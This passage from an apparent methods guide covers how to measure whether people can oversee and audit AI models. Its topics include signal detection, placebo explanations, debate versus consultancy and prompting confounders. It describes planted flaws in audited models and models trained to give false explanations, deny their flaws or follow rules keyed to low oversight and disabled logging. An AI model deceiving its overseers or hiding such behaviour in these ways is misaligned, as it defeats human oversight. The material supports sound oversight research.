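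The tool helped two more people succeed, but it appears to slow people down if the researchers average only the successful searches, which took 15 minutes without the tool and 32.5 with it. Statisticians call the unfinished searches censored, meaning that the true time is known only to be longer than 60 minutes. The usual way to include them is a Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of people who have succeeded by each point in time and counts everyone for as long as they were searching. The curve also gives the average time spent searching up to the limit, known as the restricted mean. In the example, this is (10 + 20 + 60 + 60)/4 = 37.5 minutes without the tool and 32.5 with it. By this measure, Hong and colleagues found that people with language models succeeded at one task about six days sooner (p = 0.02).

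The method assumes that people who stop early would have done about as well as those who continue. That is reasonable if a fire alarm interrupts them, but not if they give up because they are stuck. An auditor who gives up should therefore count as still searching until the time limit.

Partial credit can recover some information when almost everyone fails a task. Hong and colleagues split four of their tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of the steps, more people completed the step with language models than without. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further. The pass-or-fail measure missed this because people with language models didn't finish more often. But getting further through an audit has little value if the auditor still doesn't find the flaw. Partial credit works best as a second measure, with the points for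 each step fixed before the data are collected.

Some measures apply only to people who have already succeeded at an earlier step. Schröppel measured how often participants' feedback led the AI to correct a wrong answer, which required them to notice the error first. Only 13 of the 37 people with structured reasoning ever noticed one, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary reasoning. The correction rates (36% and 60%) therefore compare only the people who noticed an error, and random assignment no longer guarantees that these two groups are similar. Counting every wrong answer, noticed or not, would avoid this problem.

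Confidence is a poor substitute for any of these measures, as the overconfident participants in *Looks Fine to Me* showed.

### Telling detection from suspicion

Every model in the auditing study described so far has a planted flaw, so an auditor who distrusts every model can't be wrong. The group needs to add models without planted flaws. It should tell the auditors that some models have no planted flaw, but not how many, because auditors who know the number can stop when they reach it.

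With both kinds of model in the study, the group can calculate two rates. The hit rate is the share of flawed models that auditors report as flawed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound models that they report as flawed. Suppose these are the results:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 69% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 22% |

A study that included only flawed models would report a 19-point improvement. The group can use signal detection theory to find out whether auditors really got better at telling flawed models from sound ones. The theory assumes that every model arouses some suspicion in the auditor, who reports a flaw whenever that suspicion passes a threshold. The levels of suspicion form a bell curve for sound models and another of the same width, but with a higher average, for flawed models.

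Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centers. A high c means that the auditor needs a lot of evidence before reporting a flaw. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

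The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(69%) is 0.50, z(10%) is −1.28 and z(22%) is −0.77. Without the tool, d′ is 0 + 1.28 = 1.28 and c is 0.64. With the tool, d′ is 0.50 + 0.77 = 1.27 and c is 0.14. The tool has made auditors more willing to report a flaw without changing their sensitivity, and an instruction to be more suspicious could have had the same effect.

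Overall accuracy wouldn't have revealed this. If half of the models are flawed, accuracy rises from 70% to 73.5%, because the auditors had been too reluctant to report flaws in a study where flaws were so common. Flaws may be much rarer in practice. Among 10,000 outputs of which 100 are flawed, auditors would catch 69 flaws instead of 50, but false alarms would rise from 990 to about 2,180, so the share of reports that are correct would fall from 4.8% to 3.1%.

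This happened in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), where 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations lowered people's criterion by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on how the AI presented them, but neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between conditions. Each person made only 20 judgments, so the experiment could have missed a small effect on d′, but the shift in the criterion was clear.

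The most extreme case comes from AI overseers rather than people. Chen and colleagues had five language models check restaurant recommendations, half of which violated one of the user's requirements. The recommendations came with varying amounts of detail about how they had been checked, from none to a great deal. The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, so the change appeared only in the false alarms. As the detail increased, one of the five models went from rejecting 58% of the sound recommendations to rejecting 96%.

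Research on a game that teaches people to spot fake news shows that the choice of test items can mislead. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* warns that, with certain sets of items, a general shift in suspicion can look like a benefit of the game. It also cites an experiment in which the game made people rate true items as more reliable when half of the items were true, but not when most were false. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, researchers swapped the headlines that people saw before and after playing and found no significant change in discrimination or bias. An equal mix of flawed and sound models is a sensible default for the auditing group, but the criterion measured with that mix may not hold where flaws are rare.

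These calculations need more items than an auditing study usually has. A hit rate of 100% or a false-alarm rate of 0% makes d′ infinite. The standard correction, used for example in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of reports and 1 to the number of items. With four flawed and four sound models, a perfect auditor gets corrected rates of 4.5/5 and 0.5/5, so d′ can't exceed 2.56. With 20 of each, the limit is about 3.96. The theory also assumes idealized bell curves, so researchers should always report the two raw rates as well.

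If researchers fine-tune only the flawed models, a tool that detects traces of fine-tuning will appear to detect flaws, so the sound models need similar training on harmless material. The sound models may also have flaws that nobody planted. If an auditor reports something unexpected, researchers should check whether it is true before counting it as a false alarm.

### Six ways to show a model's reasoning

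Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, measured detection, location, false alarms and preference in a single experiment, and each gave a different picture. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and kept only problems that it solved correctly in all six. For nine of these problems, they then inserted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and checked each one by hand. This produced 42 flawed solutions. (For the factual problems, they could insert errors cleanly in only two of the formats.)

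Fifty people recruited in university classes each checked one problem in all six formats, in random order. Some of the solutions contained errors. For each solution, participants picked the step with the error, "No error" or "I cannot determine". At the end of the session, they chose the format that had helped them most.

| Format | Flagged a flawed solution | Located the error | Flagged a sound solution | Preferred by |
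|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (13%) | 3 people |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 11 |
| Several sampled chains of reasoning | 43 of 46 (93%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (13%) | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 (96%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 13 |
| Subproblems solved in turn | 24 of 26 (92%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 11 |
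| Reusable template | 26 of 27 (96%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 7 |

Detection was at the ceiling in every format, so the formats would have looked equally good on that measure alone. Flawed solutions may have stood out because people saw the same problem six times and could notice when one solution disagreed with the others.

Location accuracy differs clearly between the formats. People who picked a step were right 95% of the time with step-by-step reasoning but only 57% of the time with a plan followed by a solution. A simple test that treats the responses as independent gives a p-value of about 0.004. These percentages leave out people who noticed nothing or answered "I cannot determine", but including them changes little (21 of 24 correct against 12 of 24).

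The false-alarm results are much weaker. Lim and colleagues emphasize that solving subproblems in turn produced 2.7 times the false-alarm rate of step-by-step reasoning. But that is a difference of three responses, and the same simple test gives a p-value of about 0.24. They also counted "I cannot determine" as flagging an error, so some of the false alarms may have come from people who were merely unsure. *Socially fluent AI* kept "Not sure" answers separate, which seems better.

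Participants also had to choose the type of error from a menu. With the plan format, none of the 12 people who had located the error chose the right type. It is unlikely that all 12 misunderstood what they had just found, so the menu probably confused them, which a pilot would have revealed.

Preference was a poor guide to performance. The plan format got the most votes, 13, although people located errors with it little more than half the time. Step-by-step reasoning, the best format for locating errors, got 11. The two-vote gap means nothing in itself, but a designer who relied on the votes would have had no reason to choose the better format. Schröppel found a similar mismatch. People rated the structured reasoning as more useful and easier to use, but they judged solutions no more accurately with it.

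### Checking the range before the main study

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of testing whether a task leaves room for improvement before comparing tools on it. The study used Two4Two, a generator of artificial images that lets researchers decide what a model will learn. The images show two imaginary animals made of eight blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. Researchers can also make one animal bluer or rounder than the other on average, so that a model trained on the images picks up these biases. Participants have no prior expertise about these animals.

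Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) introduced the generator in *Two4Two* and checked the difficulty with 30 people, who looked at images sorted by the model's predictions. 83% of participants saw that the model used limb position, but only 43% noticed a color bias and 47% a rotation bias.

Sixt and colleagues repeated the check with 50 people and a new set of biases. Participants saw only the sorted images, which would later serve as the comparison condition, and rated each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the model. Of the 43 people whose answers the researchers kept, 86% were right about the legs but only 49% about color. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance and concluded that a better method had room to improve on the sorted images.

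They then randomly assigned 240 people to three methods and kept the answers of 192. Some saw the sorted images again. Others saw counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered step by step to change the model's prediction. The rest saw concepts, which are sets of images with highlighted regions that the model treats as similar. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Attribute | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
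|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Color (relevant) | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Shape of the blocks (relevant) | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| Average | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals did no better than the sorted images overall (p = 0.44), while concepts did far worse. Guessing would have given 50%, so the concepts seem to have led people to wrong answers instead of leaving them unsure. The researchers excluded 21 of 80 people from the concept group and 9 of 80 from the sorted-image group because of their written answers. This makes the groups less comparable, but it is hardly enough to explain a gap of almost 50 points.

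The range check had shown room for improvement on color, but the main measure in the comparison with counterfactuals was an average over five attributes, and people with the sorted images were already above 85% on three of them. The average also combined a 23-point gain on color with a 17-point loss on the background, where some people took a faint change in the altered images as a sign that the background mattered. Both differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, although the researchers hadn't planned those tests in advance. A research group should check the range of the exact measure it will use in its main analysis.

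### A pilot and a rule for changing difficulty

The auditing group can use the pilot that times its tasks to check the range of scores as well. About ten testers who resemble the real auditors should examine the eight flawed models and some sound ones without the tool, under the final instructions, time limit and scoring rules. The group records what the testers report, where, when, and how they describe it.

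The group then checks that the scores are clearly worse than perfect, since otherwise the task is too easy, and clearly better than random, since otherwise it is too hard. Stein and Williamson (2022), in *Evaluating Bayesian Model Visualisations*, did this after 22 volunteers answered 24 kinds of question about a statistical model. Three of the 24 looked too easy, which the researchers learned only after collecting the data. None looked too hard when compared with 1,000 simulated random answers for each question, though the researchers point out that beating random answers is an easy standard to meet.

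The rule for changing the difficulty should be in writing before the pilot starts. The earlier calculation suggests one for open descriptions, where guessing plays almost no part:

| Flaws found without the tool | What to do |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Allow more time. If most testers had already given up, say what general kind of flaw to look for, or train the flaw in so that it shows more often. |
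| 25% to 60% | Keep the tasks as they are. |
| Above 60% | Shorten the time if most testers finished early. Otherwise, make the flaws show less often. |

For a multiple-choice task, the group should first correct the scores for guessing. After any change, it should repeat the pilot with new testers.

The rule uses the average over all flaws because ten testers are too few to show much about any single one. If 20% of auditors would find a flaw, there is still an 11% chance that all ten testers will miss it. Pilots can still roughly sort tasks by difficulty. Pesenti and colleagues used pilots with 19 and 20 people to pick easy and difficult images for their two experiments. In the first pilot, participants answered correctly on 98% of the easy images with a correct box and 71% of the difficult ones. But some images will have landed at either extreme by luck, so the difference is likely to shrink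 with new participants.

Two or three more testers should try the tasks with the tool. If they find every flaw, scores with the tool will reach the maximum in the main study and understate the tool's benefit, so the group may want harder flaws. The group shouldn't use these sessions to choose the flaws on which the tool does best, because the choice of tasks would then determine the main study's result.

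## What the tool is compared with

Suppose auditors find 40% of the planted flaws without the tool and 60% with it. How impressive the improvement is depends on what they had without the tool. If they had only a one-page summary of each model, almost anything might have helped. If they could chat freely with each model, knew the best prompting techniques and had just as much time, the improvement makes a strong case for the tool.

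A comparison group always has some technology. One of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed gave the example of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, so a study of Copilot measures its advantage over autocomplete. Each possible comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison condition | What a gain over it would show |
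|---|---|
| No aid | The tool is better than nothing |
| The best simple method, such as browsing a sorted list of inputs and outputs | The tool adds something to what is already easy to get |
| A placebo, which looks like the tool but contains no information | The content of the tool's output matters, not just its presence |
| No tool, but equal extra time | The gain doesn't come from working longer |
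| The AI's answer without its explanation or critique | The explanation or critique adds something to the answer |
| Accepting the AI's answer every time | The person's judgment adds something to the AI |

Simple methods can be hard to beat. In the experiment with imaginary animals, altered images did no better overall than a sorted set of ordinary images.

The effect of extra time can also be mistaken for a benefit of the tool. In the earlier example where an average search takes 60 minutes without the tool, auditors with 40 minutes per model find 49% of the flaws. With 20 more minutes, they would find 63%. If the tool group gets those 20 minutes to read the tool's output and the comparison group doesn't, a useless tool could appear to raise the share of flaws found by almost 15 percentage points.

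The last comparison in the table needs no participants. If the AI answers every question, researchers can calculate the score someone would get by accepting all of its answers.

### Explanations that contain no information

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) describes a large experiment with placebo explanations. The researchers recruited 796 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, showed them ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices, and asked them to choose the model in each pair that they thought would be more accurate. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right choice.

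For each model, participants saw a bar chart of the inputs that supposedly mattered most, such as the number of bedrooms. Each person saw charts from only one source. Two of the sources, ridge and lasso regression, are simple models whose own weights serve as the explanation. The third, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a more complex model's prediction. The fourth was the placebo, in which the bars were random numbers. Some people saw data with 19 numeric inputs (dense), and others saw data with eight more inputs, mostly categories (sparse). These were the shares of correct choices:

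| Source of the bars | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

On the sparse data, SHAP beat the placebo, random bars, by only 9 points. Its advantage seems to be almost 20 points when compared with guessing, which would give 50%, but the random bars also added 10. Lasso looks slightly helpful on the same data when compared with guessing and harmful when compared with the placebo.

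Random bars can't help anyone choose, so participants must have used something else. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people picked the model that showed the smaller error on screen, although the instructions told them not to rely on it. They call this speculation, but it fits the results well. That shortcut gives the right answer for five of the ten dense pairs and six of the ten sparse ones, which almost exactly matches the placebo scores. It would also explain how ridge could do worse than random numbers, by drawing people away from a shortcut that happened to work.

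Each cell of the table has roughly 100 people, so chance variation between participants is unlikely to explain SHAP's 9-point advantage. The advantage could still depend on which ten pairs were used, since they varied widely in difficulty.

The experiment had no group without bars, so it can't show whether the placebo itself helped or hurt. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), a follow-up to the chess experiment described earlier, included all three conditions. In it, 189 people chose the age at which hypothetical Americans should claim Social Security, the public pension, to get the largest total payout. Everyone practiced on ten scenarios and saw the best age after each. One group also got useful explanations, another got explanations with no new information, and the third got none. All three groups then took a test without help.

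The useful explanations reduced errors compared with the placebo (p = 0.0025), but the difference from no explanation was less certain (p = 0.073). Because the groups were equal in size, these p-values imply that the placebo group did slightly worse than the group with no explanation, though that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.47). Participants given useful explanations also earned larger bonuses, which were calculated from the same answers, than those given the placebo (p = 0.0075) or no explanation (p = 0.036). A placebo can waste people's time, and participants had only seven and a half minutes for the ten practice scenarios. A study that compares a tool only with a placebo may therefore exaggerate its benefit over having no tool.

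For the auditing study, the group could make a placebo by showing auditors descriptions of another model's activations. That model should have no planted flaws. Otherwise, auditors might spend an hour looking for a flaw that the model they are auditing doesn't have, and the placebo would make their audits worse instead of having no effect.

### How a person and a model can beat both without any checking

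Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested whether people could get reliable answers out of an unreliable model by chatting with it. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are better than their supervisors at the task. The researchers used two sets of four-option questions. One came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The other came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words, and people had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. These were the average scores:

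| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning step by step | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone, which looks like evidence that they caught some of its mistakes.

Each average in the study came from only four people. The researchers recruited five for each task but removed one who scored far higher than the rest without help (84% on exam questions, 89% on story questions). Including that person would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. Everyone worked with the model first and then without it. Bowman and colleagues point out that learning would therefore favor the unaided condition, but fatigue after 100 questions would favor the assisted one. The gains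 of 18 and 28 points are probably too large for these problems to explain.

But people could have made such gains without catching any mistakes. Suppose they answer a question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accept whatever the model says. Let k be the share of questions a person knows and m the model's accuracy. The earlier formula for lucky guesses applies, with a chance of 1 in 4 alone and m with the model:

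accuracy alone = k + (1 − k)/4

accuracy with the model = k + (1 − k)m

For people to score 57.2% alone on the exam questions, k must be about 0.43. With m = 0.572, the second formula gives 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The observed score was 75.4%.

The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes that people always recognize what they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they know and those they don't. On the story questions, the calculation gives 72%, about 5 points less than people achieved. People may have done some real checking there, since they could search the story for quotes the model supplied.

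This strategy stops being useful as models improve. The gain over the model alone is k(1 − m), which shrinks as m rises, while the gain over the person alone keeps growing:

| Model alone | Person with the model | Gain over the person alone | Gain over the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 76% | 18 points | 18 points |
| 75% | 86% | 29 points | 11 points |
| 95% | 97% | 40 points | 2 points |

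A study that compares assisted people only with unaided people would show oversight steadily improving, even though nobody checks the model. If the model eventually knows everything the person knows, the last column falls to zero.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) proposed this explanation after reanalyzing the conversations from the experiment. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one (p = 0.013). The gap was wider in a replication with a stronger model (3.6 and 5.8). A conference version, also titled *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), adds that people were most often right when they asked the model nothing. The story questions showed no such pattern.

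All of this fits the strategy of answering what you know and deferring on the rest, but it doesn't prove that people used it. Difficult questions would lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers even if everyone checked carefully.

### Testing people against plain acceptance

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two answer options.

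In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, once alone and again after chatting with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for exactly three of each person's four. Accepting it every time would score 75%. People scored 55% alone and 71% after the chat, which was 16 points higher than with no aid but 4 points lower than if they had accepted the model's answers instead of using their own judgment (p = 0.007).

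Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, and the planned test found no clear difference in how much the two groups improved (p = 0.43). The arguments did help on questions the model had answered wrongly (p < 0.001). This is the experiment's most promising result, because an oversight tool matters most when the model is wrong. But the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

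People correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong when asked directly. Checking doesn't explain all of these successes, because in 20 of them the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning.

The second experiment gave people more time and better pay. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks, at $17.50 per question. Everyone read an answer from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48 questions. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they spent about 20 minutes per question on online research after reading its answer. A random half also got six questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Because both halves had the same answer and the same research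 time, the comparison isolates the effect of these guiding questions.

People with the guidance scored 73% and people without it scored 74% (p = 0.19). The data rule out more than a very small benefit on these questions, but better guidance could still help. Experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a layperson toward the right answer in cases where GPT-4 was wrong.

Both groups again scored close to the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer. Scores varied little from person to person, with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points, as one would expect if most people usually went along with GPT-4. Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong. Several people explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as confirmation.

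Ten more people answered the questions using web search but no AI. They averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. The researchers didn't assign them at random, and the average of so few people is uncertain by about 9 points either way. Still, GPT-4's answer may have added little to 20 minutes of searching, and the researchers couldn't have seen this without the search-only group.

### What debate has to beat

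The choice of comparison matters most in research on debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend against a capable opponent. Researchers have compared debate with several simpler methods:

| Method | What the judge gets |
|---|---|
| Consultancy | One expert argues for an answer that the researchers choose at random, so it is wrong half the time |
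| Open consultancy | One expert argues for the answer it would give if asked directly |
| Double consultancy | Two separate arguments, one for each answer, with no replies |
| Debate | Two experts argue for opposite answers and reply to each other |

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case, to represent an AI that argues skillfully for falsehoods. Its 19 participants, many from New York University's debate team, took turns as experts and judges. The experts had read a story and could show the judge short quotes from it. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Each consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, so the total limit per round was the same for both methods, but judges ended debates sooner, making them about a third shorter overall. The consultancies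 began four months after the debates, when the judges had probably had more practice, which should have made the gap in accuracy smaller. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, the study found no difference between the two methods.

A few months later, debate did better than consultancy with AI experts too. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo as the expert and limited every transcript to 900 words. Human judges were right 60% of the time with only the question and the two answers, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Debate therefore raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over no aid and 10 over consultancy. But a language model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so judges would probably have done better still by accepting an honest model's answer.

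Khan and colleagues found that making consultants more persuasive lowered an AI judge's accuracy, while making debaters more persuasive raised it. The advantage of debate over consultancy therefore depends on how persuasive the researchers make the consultant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models (2026)* objects that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak, and recommends open consultancy as the cleaner comparison. An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose judges accept a consultant's answer 90% of the time when it is right and 42% of the time when it is wrong. In ordinary consultancy, they score (0.90 + 0.58)/2 = 74%, as in the first debate study. Now suppose that the AI's own answers are right 90% of the time, and that debate gives 84% regardless:

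| Method | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when the AI's own answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the AI's answer every time | 90% | 0% |
| Open consultancy | 87% | 58% |
| Debate | 84% | 84% |

Debate beats ordinary consultancy by 10 points but loses to open consultancy by 3 and to plain acceptance by 6. However, it is by far the best at catching the AI's mistakes. If the AI might be deceptive, plain acceptance is not a real option, and the right-hand column matters most. Researchers should report the middle column too, because it matters most when the AI is usually right and the goal is just to get accurate answers. In 2026, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a leading model.

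A comparison with double consultancy tests only whether the replies in a debate add anything to reading a case for each side. Recchia and colleagues report that Arnesen and colleagues, who introduced double consultancy, found it the strongest of their comparison methods.

Two later experiments tested debate on people who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. Among people with mainstream views, consultancy was about twice as likely as debate to increase confidence in a wrong answer (20.0% versus 9.9%).

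Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared people's final answers with their own earlier ones. They ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51% to 49% with consultancy.

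This doesn't clearly show that debate beats consultancy. The debate group happened to start below 50%, so even random second answers would have raised its score. The final scores differ by 9 points, but judging from the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so the standard error of the difference is almost 8 points. Two other groups in the study that also read debates provide better evidence for debate. They started near 50% and improved by 11 and 4 points, although neither gain was significant on its own.

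Carro and colleagues also gave the questions to weaker AI models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash. Before reading any debate, five commercial models answered between 85% and 93% correctly. Someone who accepted the answers of any one of them would have done far better than the human judges did after a debate. The experiment therefore tests whether people can change their minds for good reasons rather than how best to get these answers.

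### What prompting alone would have revealed

Interpretability tools face a similar problem. In the earlier example, a tool's descriptions led an auditor to a model's bias against certain nationalities. If asking the model a good question would have revealed the same bias, then reading its internals added nothing beyond what the auditor could have learned by asking.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder and build a test that controls for it. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. One model might say yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. Each input had ten fields, and the rule used one to four of them. They trained a third of the models to explain their rule honestly and a third to give a confident but false explanation. The rest had no training in explaining themselves.

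AI agents then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. Some agents also got the model's own explanation, which the researchers elicited by starting its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because". Others got the output of an interpretability tool. These were the average shares of correct predictions:

| What the agent had | Honest models | Models without explanation training | Misleading models |
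|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Plus circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching scores how much each field contributed to a decision. With honest models, it looks 6 points better than having the decisions alone but 2 points worse than asking the model to explain itself. It beats both alternatives only when the model's explanation is missing or false. Circuit tracing, which maps the chain of internal features behind an output, gave no reliable benefit in any column.

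Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let I be the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the earlier decisions, the model's explanation and the new input already give. For an ideal predictor, the gain in accuracy is at most

√(I/2)

An I of 0.02 nats (a standard unit of information) allows a gain of at most 10 points. If I is zero, the tool can't help an ideal predictor.

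Human auditors aren't ideal predictors, so a tool could help them just by presenting the same information more clearly or quickly than a long chat would. That benefit wouldn't be evidence that the tool reveals something hidden. To support that stronger claim, researchers have to teach auditors in the comparison condition the best prompting techniques and let them send as many messages as they like. The researchers should also plant flaws that the models deny when asked, as in AuditBench.

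### Expectations, training and outside help

Even with the right comparison condition, the two conditions can differ in ways unrelated to the tool. Paskov and colleagues collected such problems in their interviews, along with remedies that practitioners use or propose. Most of the remedies are sensible, but they are based on experience rather than on tests of whether they work.

People know when they are using an AI tool, and they may try harder because they expect it to help. In drug trials, researchers prevent this by giving the comparison patients an identical-looking placebo. The practitioners thought this kind of blinding was often impossible with AI, though researchers can still hide the conditions from whoever scores the results. Auditing tools may be easier to disguise than chatbots. The group could tell its auditors that they will try two versions of a tool, and reveal only after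 the study ends that one was a placebo.

Participants also vary in their skill with AI. One practitioner expected complete beginners to benefit little, but thought they might do much better after six months of practice. The interviewees suggested measuring this skill before the study, balancing it between the groups and giving everyone introductory training. But training can create a new imbalance. If auditors spend an hour learning the tool and the instructor's examples show where flaws tend to be, the lesson rather than the tool may produce the gain. The comparison group should therefore get an equally long lesson in auditing by chat, with the same examples.

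The comparison condition can also fail because participants secretly use AI. A chatbot is easier to get than a trial drug, since anyone with a browser can open one. If the tool's true effect is T and a share q of the comparison group gets its full benefit this way, the study will measure an effect of T(1 − q). For example, if the true effect is 20 points and a quarter of the group cheats, the study will measure 15 points.

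Practitioners suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, monitoring AI use and keeping the two groups apart so that they don't swap tips. Some let participants admit at the end that they broke the rules, without losing their pay. Bonuses for good results make participants work harder but also give them a reason to cheat.

Researchers can then remove the people who broke the rules, but this can bias the comparison. If struggling participants are the most likely to cheat, removing them leaves stronger performers in the comparison group and makes the tool look worse. It is safer to keep everyone in their assigned condition for the main analysis and exclude the rule-breakers only in a second analysis.

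Banning AI assistants may not be the right comparison. Professional auditors already use them, so a group that wants to know whether its tool would improve auditors' work should allow the same assistant in both conditions. It should also keep the assistant's version the same throughout the study. One practitioner noticed that a model had begun refusing many more requests while the team was still designing its study. In a crossover, such a change between periods would be a period effect if it affected both conditions equally, but it would bias the result if it affected auditors without the tool more.

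With only 24 auditors, the research group can't run every comparison. The best choice for its single comparison condition is to have skilled auditors chat with the models for the same amount of time, because that is what auditors would do if the tool didn't exist. The group can add one more comparison with almost no extra work by asking each model directly whether it has a flaw and scoring the answers by the same rules as the auditors' reports.

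## Sample size, analysis and reporting

The group has chosen its comparison condition and now has to check whether 24 auditors are enough. That depends on the smallest benefit the study needs to detect.

### The smallest benefit that matters

The best effect size to plan around is the smallest benefit that would change someone's decision. Suppose an audit by chat costs $10,000 and finds 40% of the flaws, or $250 per percentage point. If the tool adds $2,500 to each audit, auditors must find another 10% of the flaws to match that rate. A gain of 5 percentage points might be real but wouldn't justify the price. The group therefore plans to detect a gain of 10 points, which is an average of 0.4 more flaws found per set of four.

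Researchers often plan around a conventional effect size instead. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested a chatbot that corrects people's misreadings of AI explanations. They entered a "medium" effect into a standard power calculator, which gave a sample of 53 people for each of six conditions. With three groups whose averages are evenly spaced, a medium effect means a gap of 0.61 standard deviations between the highest and lowest averages. In the auditing study that would be about 18 points, and researchers can't tell from the label "medium" whether a smaller gap would also matter. The sample turned out to be ample, because the full chatbot raised accuracy by 27 points for one kind of explanation and 32 for the other.

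*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) comes closer to starting from a decision. The researchers compared automatic scores for explanations with people's ratings, and they argued that a correlation below 0.30 would have little practical use. But with 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, they had 80% power only for correlations of at least 0.50. They would have detected a correlation of 0.40 only 50% to 60% of the time, even though it is above their 0.30 threshold.

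A small pilot can't establish the effect size either. Wang, Eiselmayer and colleagues (2020) warn in *Argus* that a large effect in a small pilot can mislead researchers into running an underpowered main study.

### Power for the running example

The calculation for the auditing study rests on these assumptions:

- Auditors' scores have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points in each condition (1.2 flaws out of four).
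- The correlation between an auditor's two scores is 0.5.
- The tool helps equally in both periods, and nothing carries over.
- The sequences have equal numbers of auditors, and nobody drops out.
- The group uses a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the estimate follows a bell curve.
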